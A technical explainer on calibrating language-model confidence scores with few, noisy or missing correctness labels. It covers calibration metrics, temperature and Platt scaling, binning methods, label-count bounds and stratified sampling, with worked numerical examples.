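# Fitting confidence calibrators with scarce, noisy or missing correctness labels

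## Confidence scores, correctness labels and calibrators

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its predictions matches the share of those predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct.

Language models do not meet this standard automatically, and people and programs act on their confidence scores. A help desk might send out every answer with a confidence above 0.9 and hand the rest to an employee. If only seven in ten of the answers above 0.9 are right, more wrong answers go out than anyone planned for, and nothing crashes to reveal the problem, as Khan and Misri (2026) point out in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*.

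The usual remedy is to leave the trained model unchanged and fit a small function, the calibrator, that converts the raw confidence into an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Fitting it requires a calibration set of the model's answers, kept separate from the test set, each with a confidence score and a correctness label that marks it right or wrong. The labels are often hard to obtain, while the scores usually take little effort.

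### What a calibrated score is

A confidence score is any number from 0 to 1 that a model, or a method applied to it, attaches to an answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and gives each a probability, so one score is the probability of the answer's tokens, usually taken as a geometric mean so that an answer doesn't score lower just for being longer. A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or sample several answers to the same question and use the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the same answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) describes another widely used score, P(True). The developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

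None of these scores is guaranteed to equal the probability that the answer is correct. For example, a model can assign a probability near 1 to the last token of a sum because that token follows from its earlier reasoning, even if that reasoning contains a mistake.

Write c for the score and y for the label, with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. The scores are calibrated if

P(y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every p that occurs as a score.

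Calibration is a claim about averages, and a weaker one than it may seem. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, construct a predictor that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every case. It is right 20% of the time on half of the cases and always right on the other half. Its overall accuracy is therefore 60%, which makes it perfectly calibrated even though 0.6 is far from its accuracy on either half.

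### Measuring calibration on ten answers

Suppose a model has answered ten questions and someone has marked the answers.

| Answer | Confidence | Label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | right | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.91 | wrong | 0.8281 |
| D | 0.88 | wrong | 0.7744 |
| E | 0.78 | right | 0.0484 |
| F | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 |
| G | 0.70 | right | 0.0900 |
| H | 0.65 | wrong | 0.4225 |
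| I | 0.55 | right | 0.2025 |
| J | 0.45 | wrong | 0.2025 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Since a given score may occur only once, the usual estimate groups nearby scores into bins and compares the two averages inside each:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With five bins of width 0.2, the ten answers fall into three of them.

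| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | A to D | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.172 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | E to H | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | I, J | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.184, and nearly all of it comes from the top bin, where the model is badly overconfident. The same answers would give an ECE of 0.16 with one bin and 0.344 with ten, so an ECE reported without its binning rule is hard to interpret, especially on a small sample.

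The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and label:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

The last column of the first table adds up to 2.634, so the Brier score is 0.263. Answers C and D alone account for 1.60 of that sum. Log loss applies a harsher penalty to confident mistakes:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Under log loss, a wrong answer with confidence 0.91 adds 2.41 to the sum, one at 0.99 adds 4.61, and one at exactly 1 makes the sum infinite. Both the Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, meaning that reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, so developers usually fit calibrators by minimizing one or the other.

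Replacing all ten scores with 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, but makes the scores useless for telling good answers from bad ones. AUROC measures this loss. It is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher score in 15 of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.625, while the constant score gets 0.5, the same as chance. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this combination of zero ECE and an AUROC of 0.5 as a reason to report both figures. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones. A lower value can therefore mean better calibration, or better separation with worse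 calibration, as *Probability calibration*, in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, warns.

### Four calibrators

Two of the standard calibrators work on log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), which map the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts log-odds back into a probability, and q denotes the calibrated score.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one constant, T:

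q = σ( ln(c / (1 − c)) / T )

A temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. For example, T = 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1).

**Platt scaling** has a slope a and an offset b:

q = σ( a · ln(c / (1 − c)) + b )

Temperature scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, because dividing the log-odds by a positive temperature doesn't change their sign. Shen (2026) shows in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that if every raw score is above 0.5 and the model's accuracy is below 0.5, the ECE after temperature scaling still exceeds 0.5 minus the accuracy. Platt scaling can avoid this limit because its offset can shift all the scores down.

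**Histogram binning** replaces each score with the observed accuracy of its bin. For the table above, it would return 0.5 for the top bin, 0.75 for the middle bin and 0.5 for the lowest. It assumes no particular curve, and here it gives answers in the middle bin a higher score than the model's most confident answers.

**Isotonic regression** rules out such reversals. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error, choosing the steps from the data. For the ten answers, it assigns 1 to A and B, 0.6 to C through G, 0.5 to H and I, and 0 to J. Two right answers are weak evidence for a probability of 1, which suggests why the number of labels matters so much for the more flexible calibrators.

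### Scale and ordering

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when its slope is positive. AUROC depends only on which of two scores is higher. If a map g is strictly increasing, then g(c₁) > g(c₂) exactly when c₁ > c₂, so each of the 24 pairs keeps its order and AUROC does not change. Shen proves that the trade-off behind a threshold rule doesn't change either, because for any cutoff applied after calibration, there is a cutoff before calibration that keeps the same answers.

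So a calibrator of this kind corrects the confidence scores without changing their order. Answers C and D are wrong but outrank four right answers, and no choice of T (or of a and b with a positive slope) will change that. The developer can now interpret a cutoff of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning can change AUROC because the functions they fit are not strictly increasing. On the ten answers, isotonic regression creates ties that raise AUROC from 0.625 to 0.771. It was fitted to those same answers, so the gain may not hold on new ones.

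### A list of options or a single score

The account so far assumes one score per answer. Temperature scaling first became popular in a different setting, classification over a fixed list of options, and multiple-choice questions still work this way. The model produces one number, a logit, for each of K options, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

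Here z_k is the logit of option k, T = 1 gives the raw probabilities, and the confidence score is the largest p_k. Changing T never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. As T grows, the top probability falls toward 1/K, which is 0.25 with four options and well below the limit of the single-score version.

Applying a temperature in the softmax formula can change how answers to different questions are ranked, because the new top probability depends on the whole list of options and not only on the old top probability. Suppose one question has two options at 0.60 and 0.40, and another has five options, one at 0.62 and four at 0.095 each. With T = 2, the first question's top score falls to 0.55 and the second's to 0.39, which reverses their order. The guarantee about AUROC therefore holds for a temperature on one score but can fail for a temperature on a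 list of options.

Calibrating the whole list would also be more ambitious, because each option's probability would have to match how often that option is correct, given all the other probabilities. Gupta and Ramdas consider this infeasible to achieve or even verify once there are four or five options. Most work calibrates only the top answer, which requires just one score and one label marking the answer right or wrong.

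That reduction is effectively necessary for free text, because a written answer has no short list of alternatives to normalize over. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) asks the model whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" against "No" as the score, a method closely related to P(True).

### Where correctness labels come from

Whatever assigns the labels is the grader, and the form of the answer largely decides what kind of grader will do.

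Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to label. A program finds the letter in the response and compares it with the key. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) searches for the word "answer" and takes the last match if there are several. About the only things that can go wrong are an error in the key and a failure to extract the right letter.

For numerical answers, the program must also recognize equal values written differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5". Graders for mathematics therefore parse both the response and the reference into symbolic expressions and test whether they are equivalent. They still reject some correct answers in formats their rules do not cover.

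For code, the grader runs the program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark of programming problems, counts a sample as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are small checks of whether the program behaves as it should. The typical worry here is the opposite one, that a faulty program will be labeled correct because no test triggers the fault.

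Free text is the hardest to label because no set of reference answers can hold every acceptable response. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, attribute this to paraphrase, open-ended tasks, vague questions and real differences of perspective between readers. Suppose the question is who wrote *Frankenstein* and the reference is "Mary Shelley". Scoring answers by the words they share with the reference would favor the wrong answer "Percy Shelley", which shares half its words, over the correct answer "The daughter of William Godwin", which shares none.

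Some graders measure the word overlap between an answer and a reference, while others compare their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. Both methods produce a similarity score, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which an answer counts as right. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists evaluations that set the cutoff for one overlap measure, ROUGE-L, at 0.5 and others that tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. A second language model can instead judge the answer, given the question and the reference. This method handles paraphrase far better, but the judge has its own biases. Some judges can also return "not attempted", and the developer must decide whether to count those answers as wrong or exclude them from the data. Human graders are still the most trusted, but they are also the most expensive.

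A grader's false-positive rate is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the fraction of correct answers it rejects.

### Too few labels, wrong labels, no labels

All of these calculations assume that the correctness labels, in the second-to-last column of the first table, exist and are accurate. In practice, they can be scarce, noisy or missing.

Correctness labels may be scarce. A hospital that wants a calibrator for clinical answers needs clinicians to label them, and may get a hundred labels when it wanted several thousand. How useful those hundred are depends on which answers the clinicians label and on the type of calibrator. Fitting a single temperature takes fewer labels than fitting a step function with free steps.

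Correctness labels can be plentiful but wrong. A calibrator fitted to a grader's verdicts estimates the chance that the grader accepts an answer. This equals the chance that the answer is right only if the grader makes no mistakes, or if its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out at every confidence score. Testing the calibrator on labels from the same grader will not reveal the difference.

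Correctness labels may also be missing entirely, as when a company has its users' questions and the model's replies but no reference answers and nobody to mark the replies. The developer then needs either pseudo-labels, which are produced without knowing the true answers, or a calibrator fitted on another task that has labels. Both approaches rely on assumptions in place of the missing labels. For example, a developer who uses the agreement rate among a model's repeated answers to estimate accuracy assumes that the model seldom repeats the same wrong answer.

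## How many labeled answers a calibrator needs

A calibrator estimates accuracy from a sample of labeled answers, so the place to start is the noise in a single estimated accuracy. If n answers fall into a bin and each has probability p of being right, the observed accuracy of the bin varies from sample to sample with a standard error of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

| True accuracy in the bin | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
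|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.158 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.80 | 0.126 | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.007 |

With ten labels and a true accuracy of 0.8, an observed accuracy of 0.7 or 0.9 is not unusual. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, and the table counts labels for only one bin. At an accuracy of 0.8, a standard error of 0.05 requires 64 labels, so 15 bins require 960 if the answers are spread evenly among them. Scores from language models tend to cluster, however. For each of the eleven small models that Shen tested, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on every task, which leaves few answers for the lower bins.

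### Curves need fewer labels than bins

Histogram binning needs enough labels in each bin to estimate that bin's accuracy separately. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling need roughly as many labels in total as histogram binning needs per bin, because every label helps to fit the same curve, whatever its score. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares these requirements, defining calibration error as the root mean square of the gap between score and accuracy, which weights large gaps more heavily than ECE does. To reach an acceptable error e with B bins, histogram binning needs on the order of B/e² labels, while curve fitting needs on the order of 1/e². The paper also proposes a hybrid, the scaling-binning calibrator, which needs on the order of 1/e² + B.

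| Calibrator | Order | e = 0.05, B = 15 | e = 0.02, B = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | 1/e² | 400 | 2,500 |
| Scaling-binning | 1/e² + B | 415 | 2,515 |
| Histogram binning | B/e² | 6,000 | 37,500 |

Unknown constants multiply all these figures, and the full theorem for the hybrid adds factors of log B, so 415 labels is not an exact requirement. The figures are more useful for comparing methods. With fifteen bins, histogram binning needs about fifteen times as many labels as fitting a curve, but the bins add almost nothing to the number of labels the hybrid needs.

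The hybrid splits the calibration set into three parts. It fits a smooth function, such as Platt's, on the first part and uses the second to set bin edges so that each bin holds the same number of answers. On the third, it computes the average fitted value in each bin, then outputs that average for every answer in the bin. It needs fewer labeled answers than histogram binning because it averages fitted values instead of labels, which are all 0 or 1. The fitted values within one bin might range only from 0.78 to 0.83, so a few are enough to estimate their mean accurately. With 1,000 labels and 100 bins per class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error 35% lower than that of histogram binning.

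Other theoretical work supports the square-root law. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, proved that the excess loss of a fitted temperature shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. They also considered fitting a separate temperature for each predicted class. With K classes of similar size, each temperature is fitted on n/K labels, and the bound loosens by a factor of √K. Their image experiments had 5,000 labels for 100 classes, or about 50 per temperature. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that any method needs about 1/e² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an ordinary calibration error of e, and that calibration within each of many groups can require more.

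The fast rate for curves describes only how quickly the fit approaches the best curve in its family. If that curve is still off by 0.1, more labels will not remove the error.

### Checking can take more labels than fitting

Platt scaling returns a continuous range of values, so evaluators have to estimate its calibration error by grouping nearby scores into bins. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can then cancel out. Suppose half the answers in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 score 0.65 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half score 0.75 and are right 60% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its measured calibration error is zero even though every score in it is off by 0.15.

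Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can understate calibration error but never overstate it. For any choice of bins, they could construct a worst case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They found a smaller gap in practice. They fitted Platt scaling to an image classifier with 20,000 ImageNet labels, then measured its calibration error on 25,000 more. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that the true error was at least twice as high.

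Small samples push the estimate the other way. Even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, each bin's observed accuracy misses the true one by about its standard error, and the squared misses add up. The squared calibration error comes out too high by about

B · p(1 − p) / n

With 15 bins, 200 labels and accuracies near 0.8, this is 0.012, whose square root is 0.11, so a perfect calibrator would appear to be off by 11 percentage points. ECE has the same problem. Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated scores for groups of different sizes and found that the 95th percentile of ECE was 0.195 in a group of 25 answers and 0.052 in a group of 681.

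Meteorologists had already devised a correction that subtracts an estimate of the noise, a(1 − a)/(m − 1), from the squared gap of each bin with m answers and observed accuracy a. Kumar and colleagues showed that it also reduces the number of labels needed. To estimate a squared calibration error E² to within half its value, the uncorrected method needs on the order of B/E² labels, where B is the number of bins, and the corrected method needs √B/E². For E = 0.05 and 15 bins, these formulas give 6,000 and about 1,550 labels, while the hybrid calibrator took about 415 to fit. The bounds have different constants, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but a developer with enough labels to fit a calibrator often has too few to show that it works.

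Both figures apply only to calibrators that return a limited set of values, which is the main reason for the hybrid's last step. For a pure curve, measurement needs an assumption about smoothness. *The Verification Tax* (2026) assumes that the gap between accuracy and confidence changes by at most L times the change in score. Under this assumption, the best achievable error in an estimate of ECE is of order

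(L × error rate / n)^(1/3)

Because of the cube root, halving the error now takes eight times as many labels. With L = 1 and a model that is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 labels give an error of about 0.046, and reaching 0.023 takes 8,000. The formula gives a smaller error for a more accurate model, but such a model also needs a more precise estimate, since an uncertainty of 0.05 is useless when the model is wrong 3% of the time. If the uncertainty has to shrink in proportion to the model's error rate, the number of labels grows at least in proportion to one over that rate. Kumar and colleagues would object to assuming a value for L, since a developer can't check it from data.

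Replacing ECE with another measure can reduce the number of labels needed. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) divides the scores into two bins at a threshold and averages the resulting error over thresholds. Order 1/e² labels are enough to estimate this measure to within e, with no assumption about smoothness. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) proves that two other replacements, the convolved ECE and the interval calibration error, need more than order 1/e². The Brier score is an average over answers, so its standard error also falls as 1/√n. It is usually safer for choosing between two calibrators on a few hundred test answers, although it mixes calibration with how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

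### Wrong answers in the sample

These rates depend mostly on the number of labels, but a sample of the same size can be much less informative when nearly every answer in it is right. Ma and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, correctly answered 97.2% of the questions in SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. At this accuracy, a random sample of 50 answers contains 50 × 0.028 = 1.4 errors on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.972⁵⁰, or about 24%, and the chance that it contains at most one is 59%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one error requires 106 labels.

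This may look odd next to the table of standard errors, where high accuracies have the smallest ones. At 97.2%, the standard error from 50 labels is only 0.023. The trouble is that the error rate is itself only 0.028. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on log-odds, where the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 is large, and the standard error of an estimated log-odds is approximately

1 / √( n · p(1 − p) )

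When errors are rare, the standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of errors in the sample. With 50 labels, it is 0.86 for a model that is 97.2% accurate but only 0.30 for one that is 35% accurate. The more accurate model would need about 420 labels to reach 0.30.

Even a sample without errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. If all 50 answers in a sample are right, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Shen ran into this limit when using the same kind of bound to certify cutoffs from 200 labeled questions. Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.2% of the test questions wrong in ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, but 200 labels were too few to certify an error rate below 10% for it or any other model.

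### Fifty labels on arithmetic problems

Ma and colleagues directly examined the effect of calibration set size, using five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Besides SVAMP, they used GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and GSMHard, which is harder. GSM8K has 7,473 calibration questions and 1,319 test questions, GSMHard has 919 and 400, and SVAMP has 700 and 300.

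The set-size experiment used one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and scored each answer by the average probability of its final-answer tokens. It fitted isotonic regression and a scaling calibrator to random calibration sets of increasing size and measured ECE on the test questions. The scaling calibrator's curves are labeled "Platt scaling", but for this type of score the method is temperature scaling on the model's logits.

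About 50 labels reduced ECE substantially on all three datasets. GSMHard needed the fewest labels, while GSM8K and SVAMP needed more before the improvement became stable.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected errors in 50 answers | Raw ECE | ECE after isotonic regression | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.4% | 8.8 | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| SVAMP | 82.7% | 8.7 | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
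| GSMHard | 35.0% | 32.5 | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.091 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of wrong answers in the sample. On the easier datasets, a small random sample consists mostly of confident right answers, which provide little evidence of overconfidence, so they suggest including more wrong answers in the calibration set. This surely explains part of the difference, but with 50 labels, the standard error from the log-odds formula is only moderately larger for GSM8K (0.37) than for GSMHard (0.30). The raw ECE on GSMHard is also 0.622, nearly four times that on GSM8K, and even a crude correction removes most of an error that large. The finding that harder datasets need fewer labels therefore applies to the first large improvement. The experiment offers less support for the idea that they need fewer labels to reach a given final ECE, and it covers only one model.

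### Ten labels per bucket, or forty

Khan and Misri report the most detailed curves. They studied Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They sorted 1,065 synthetic questions into four buckets by question type and number of options, and fitted a separate calibrator to each bucket. A single temperature for the whole pool had raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the largest bucket was underconfident and the next largest was badly overconfident.

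They limited the number of labels per bucket and averaged the four buckets' ECEs on answers not used for fitting. Without calibration, the average was 0.143.

| Calibrator, one per bucket | Labels per bucket to bring the average below 0.093 | Average ECE with all fitting data |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 10 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.074 |

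Temperature scaling barely improved with more labels, going from 0.089 with 10 per bucket to 0.078 with 320. Platt scaling was worse with 10 labels per bucket but better from 40 onward, and it reached 0.046 with 320. Reshuffling the data changed these averages by less than 0.01, so the gap between the two methods at 320 labels is probably real.

The order of the first column matches the number of free parameters, but the comparison favors temperature scaling. Khan and Misri fitted the temperature to the whole list of option probabilities, using the identity of the correct option, while the other calibrators received only the top probability and a right-or-wrong mark. Each label therefore gave temperature scaling more information. That advantage disappears with free-text answers, which have no list of options. The bucket sizes were 681, 270, 89 and 25, and a fifth of each was kept out of the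 fit, so the smallest bucket never supplied more than 20 labels. At the "320" mark, only the largest bucket supplied 320. Each bucket has its own calibrator, so ten labels per bucket means forty labels in all.

### What more labels cannot fix

A calibrator that levels off after ten labels needs little data, but more labels will do little to correct its remaining errors. Temperature scaling, for instance, cannot move any score across 0.5, so even a temperature of 100 only lowers 0.95 to 0.507.

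Therefore, if all the raw scores are above 0.5 and the model is right 25% of the time, average confidence stays more than 0.25 above accuracy. ECE is at least as large as this gap, so it also stays above 0.25, however large the calibration set is.

Shen tested the limit with eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions, and stated its confidence as a whole number. All calibrators used the same 200 labeled questions per task, and the test sets had 1,271 questions for ARC-Challenge and 617 for TruthfulQA. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and task, the search for the best temperature reached its upper limit of 100.

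| Model and task | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC-Challenge | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 |
| Llama3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.254 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

In the first three rows, temperature scaling leaves the error just above its theoretical floor of 0.5 minus the accuracy. Platt scaling gets below that floor with the same 200 labels because it has an offset. Its scores are calibrated but not very informative. Gemma3-1B has an AUROC of 0.516 on ARC-Challenge, so its calibrated scores are about one in four for every question.

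In the last row, Qwen2.5-14B was already well calibrated on ARC-Challenge, and both methods made its calibration slightly worse. With 200 labels, the standard error of its accuracy is 0.019, nearly as large as the miscalibration the methods were meant to remove. Platt scaling has the lower ECE in 15 of the 22 combinations and temperature scaling in 6, with one tie. Temperature scaling does better only for models that are right more than 40% of the time.

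The floor does not apply when the temperature scales a list of logits, such as those over a language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. This is how temperature scaling could reduce Llama-3.1-8B's ECE to 0.091 on GSMHard, where its 35% accuracy would otherwise imply a floor of about 0.15.

### Fits that run away

Very small calibration sets can also break the fitting procedure. If every answer is labeled correct and every score is above 0.5, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and every calibrated score goes to 1. The offset in Platt scaling grows without limit for the same reason. Histogram binning and isotonic regression return 1. At an accuracy of 97.2%, about one in four samples of 50 answers would contain no wrong answers.

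The curve fitted by Platt scaling can turn into a step even when the sample contains a few errors. This happens if every right answer in the sample has a higher score than every wrong one, because log loss then keeps falling as the slope grows. In one of the small buckets of the Laya study, a standard fitting routine produced a slope of 79,820 and left the average ECE at 0.139, hardly better than no calibration. Khan and Misri reduced the ECE to 0.078 by limiting the size of each optimization step and adding a small penalty that pulls the slope toward 1 and the offset toward 0.

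John Platt had built a remedy into the method when he introduced it in 1999, for an older kind of classifier called the support vector machine. Instead of fitting the curve to labels of 1 and 0, he fitted it to slightly less extreme targets. With R right answers and W wrong ones in the calibration set, the targets are

right answers: (R + 1) / (R + 2)

wrong answers: 1 / (W + 2)

These estimates come from assuming that every probability is equally likely, then observing R or W cases with the same outcome. Log loss against a target of 0.98 is lowest at a prediction of 0.98, so raising the prediction above 0.98 toward 1 no longer reduces the loss.

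With 50 right answers and no wrong ones, the smoothed target is 51/52, and every calibrated score becomes 0.981. With 49 right and one wrong, the targets are 0.980 for the right answers and 0.333 for the wrong one. A fit with an offset matches the average target, so the average calibrated score is 0.967, while the observed accuracy is 0.98. With 970 right and 30 wrong, the targets are 0.999 and 0.031, and the smoothing has almost no effect.

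The smoothing keeps the fit finite, but the resulting 0.981 depends only on the sample size and would be the same whether the true accuracy were 0.95 or 0.999. Khan and Misri's penalty instead falls back on the model's raw score. Platt's default is more cautious for a model known to be overconfident.

### From five examples to a thousand

Early work on language models used far fewer labels. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) fitted each calibrator on five labeled examples per task and tested it on Llama-2-Chat 70B. Neither temperature scaling nor a kernel density method, which estimates accuracy from smoothed counts of right and wrong answers, worked across all the tasks. On some, both did worse than no calibration. A fixed temperature of 2.5 for every task, which needs no labels, was a strong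 baseline.

The reason is the standard error calculated at the start of this section. With a true accuracy of 0.6, five answers give a standard error of 0.22, and exactly three are right only 35% of the time. He et al. presented the five examples in all 120 possible orders, but reordering does not add questions. Their own method, which did improve on the raw scores in every task, took its target from the model's pretrained version instead of the labels.

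By 2024, the usual figure was about 1,000 labeled answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that this many were enough to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model whether its answer was right. Gains were smaller after about 5,000, in experiments with up to 20,000. But the paper fitted something much larger than a calibrator. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune the model to predict whether an answer was correct. This can change which answers score higher and so improve AUROC, which fitting a temperature to a single score cannot do. The figure of 1,000 also excludes another 2,000 labeled answers held out to fit a temperature afterward.

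Some later work does most of this kind of training without correctness labels. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) first trained models on their own agreement rates, then calibrated the result with 1,000 correctness labels, about 0.18% of the 560,000 available. The method came close to full supervision, and on tasks outside the training data it beat training on correctness labels alone.

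A thousand labels remains a common choice for plain calibrators, even those with only one parameter. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a single temperature on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions, choosing the value that minimizes ECE. Judging by the Laya curves, that is more than enough labels to fit the temperature, but it leaves less margin for measuring calibration error. With 15 bins and an accuracy near 0.5, sampling noise in 1,000 labels can make perfectly calibrated scores look miscalibrated by about 0.06.

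## Choosing which answers to label

The label counts in the previous section assume that the developer draws answers at random. A random sample needs no correction, but most of its labels go to the most common kind of answer. Since every answer has a score before anyone labels it, a developer can instead take a set number of answers from each range of scores (stratified sampling) or look for answers that are probably wrong or badly calibrated. These methods change the mix of answers in the calibration set, and the harm this does depends on the information used to select them.

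Suppose a model has produced 1,000 answers. 900 have high scores, and 5% of them are wrong. The other 100 have low scores, and half of them are wrong. The model's accuracy is (855 + 50) / 1,000, or 90.5%. A random sample of 100 would contain only about ten low-scoring answers, so the developer labels 50 from each group. On average, 47.5 of the high-scoring answers and 25 of the low-scoring ones are right, so the sample's raw accuracy is 72.5%.

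Weights repair this. Each high-scoring label stands for 900/50 = 18 answers and each low-scoring label for 100/50 = 2:

(18 × 47.5 + 2 × 25) / 1,000 = 0.905

The best way to divide the 100 labels depends on what the developer wants to estimate. If the goal is to estimate each group's accuracy, *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) gives the ideal number of labels for a group as proportional to √(pθ(1 − θ)), where p is the group's share of the answers and θ is its accuracy. If the goal is to estimate overall accuracy, the classical rule (Neyman allocation) makes the number proportional to p√(θ(1 − θ)), which favors large groups more strongly.

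| Labels (high, low) | Standard error, high group | Standard error, low group | Root mean squared error over groups, weighted by size | Standard error, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 10 (in proportion) | 0.023 | 0.158 | 0.055 | 0.026 |
| 80, 20 (best for overall accuracy) | 0.024 | 0.112 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| 57, 43 (best for group accuracies) | 0.029 | 0.076 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 50, 50 | 0.031 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 0.029 |

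A calibrator has to be right at each score, so the fourth column matters more here than the last, and an even split is close to the best. Both rules require θ, which the developer has to guess from the raw scores or a first batch of labels.

### Selecting on the score

The even split distorts overall accuracy, but the accuracy within each group is still 95% and 50%. This is true whenever the selection depends only on the score. With s = 1 for a selected answer,

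P(y = 1 | c, s = 1) = P(y = 1 | c)

because right and wrong answers with the same score have the same chance of selection. This is the probability that a calibrator estimates. Histogram binning with the two groups as its bins returns about 0.95 and 0.50 from either kind of sample, with or without weights.

The exception is a misspecified calibrator, meaning one whose family of curves doesn't include the true one. Such a calibrator has to compromise, and the mix of answers determines where. Suppose that all the high scores are 0.99 and all the low ones are 0.90. Platt scaling can match both groups exactly because it has two parameters. Temperature scaling would need a temperature of 1.56 for the first group and an infinite one for the second. Minimizing log loss on the expected labels gives these results:

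| Calibration set | Temperature | High group (true accuracy 0.95) | Low group (true accuracy 0.50) | ECE over all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.076 |
| All 1,000 answers | 1.72 | 0.935 | 0.782 | 0.042 |
| 50 from each group, no weights | 2.60 | 0.854 | 0.700 | 0.106 |
| 50 from each group, weights of 18 and 2 | 1.72 | 0.935 | 0.782 | 0.042 |

Without weights, temperature scaling is worse than no calibration, because it improves the scores of 100 answers and worsens those of the other 900. A developer who stratifies should keep the weights, since nobody can be sure that a one-parameter curve is correct.

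The selection also has to use the same score that the calibrator receives. If a developer picks answers by P(True) but calibrates their token probabilities, the equation above no longer holds, because P(True) contains information about correctness that the token probabilities lack.

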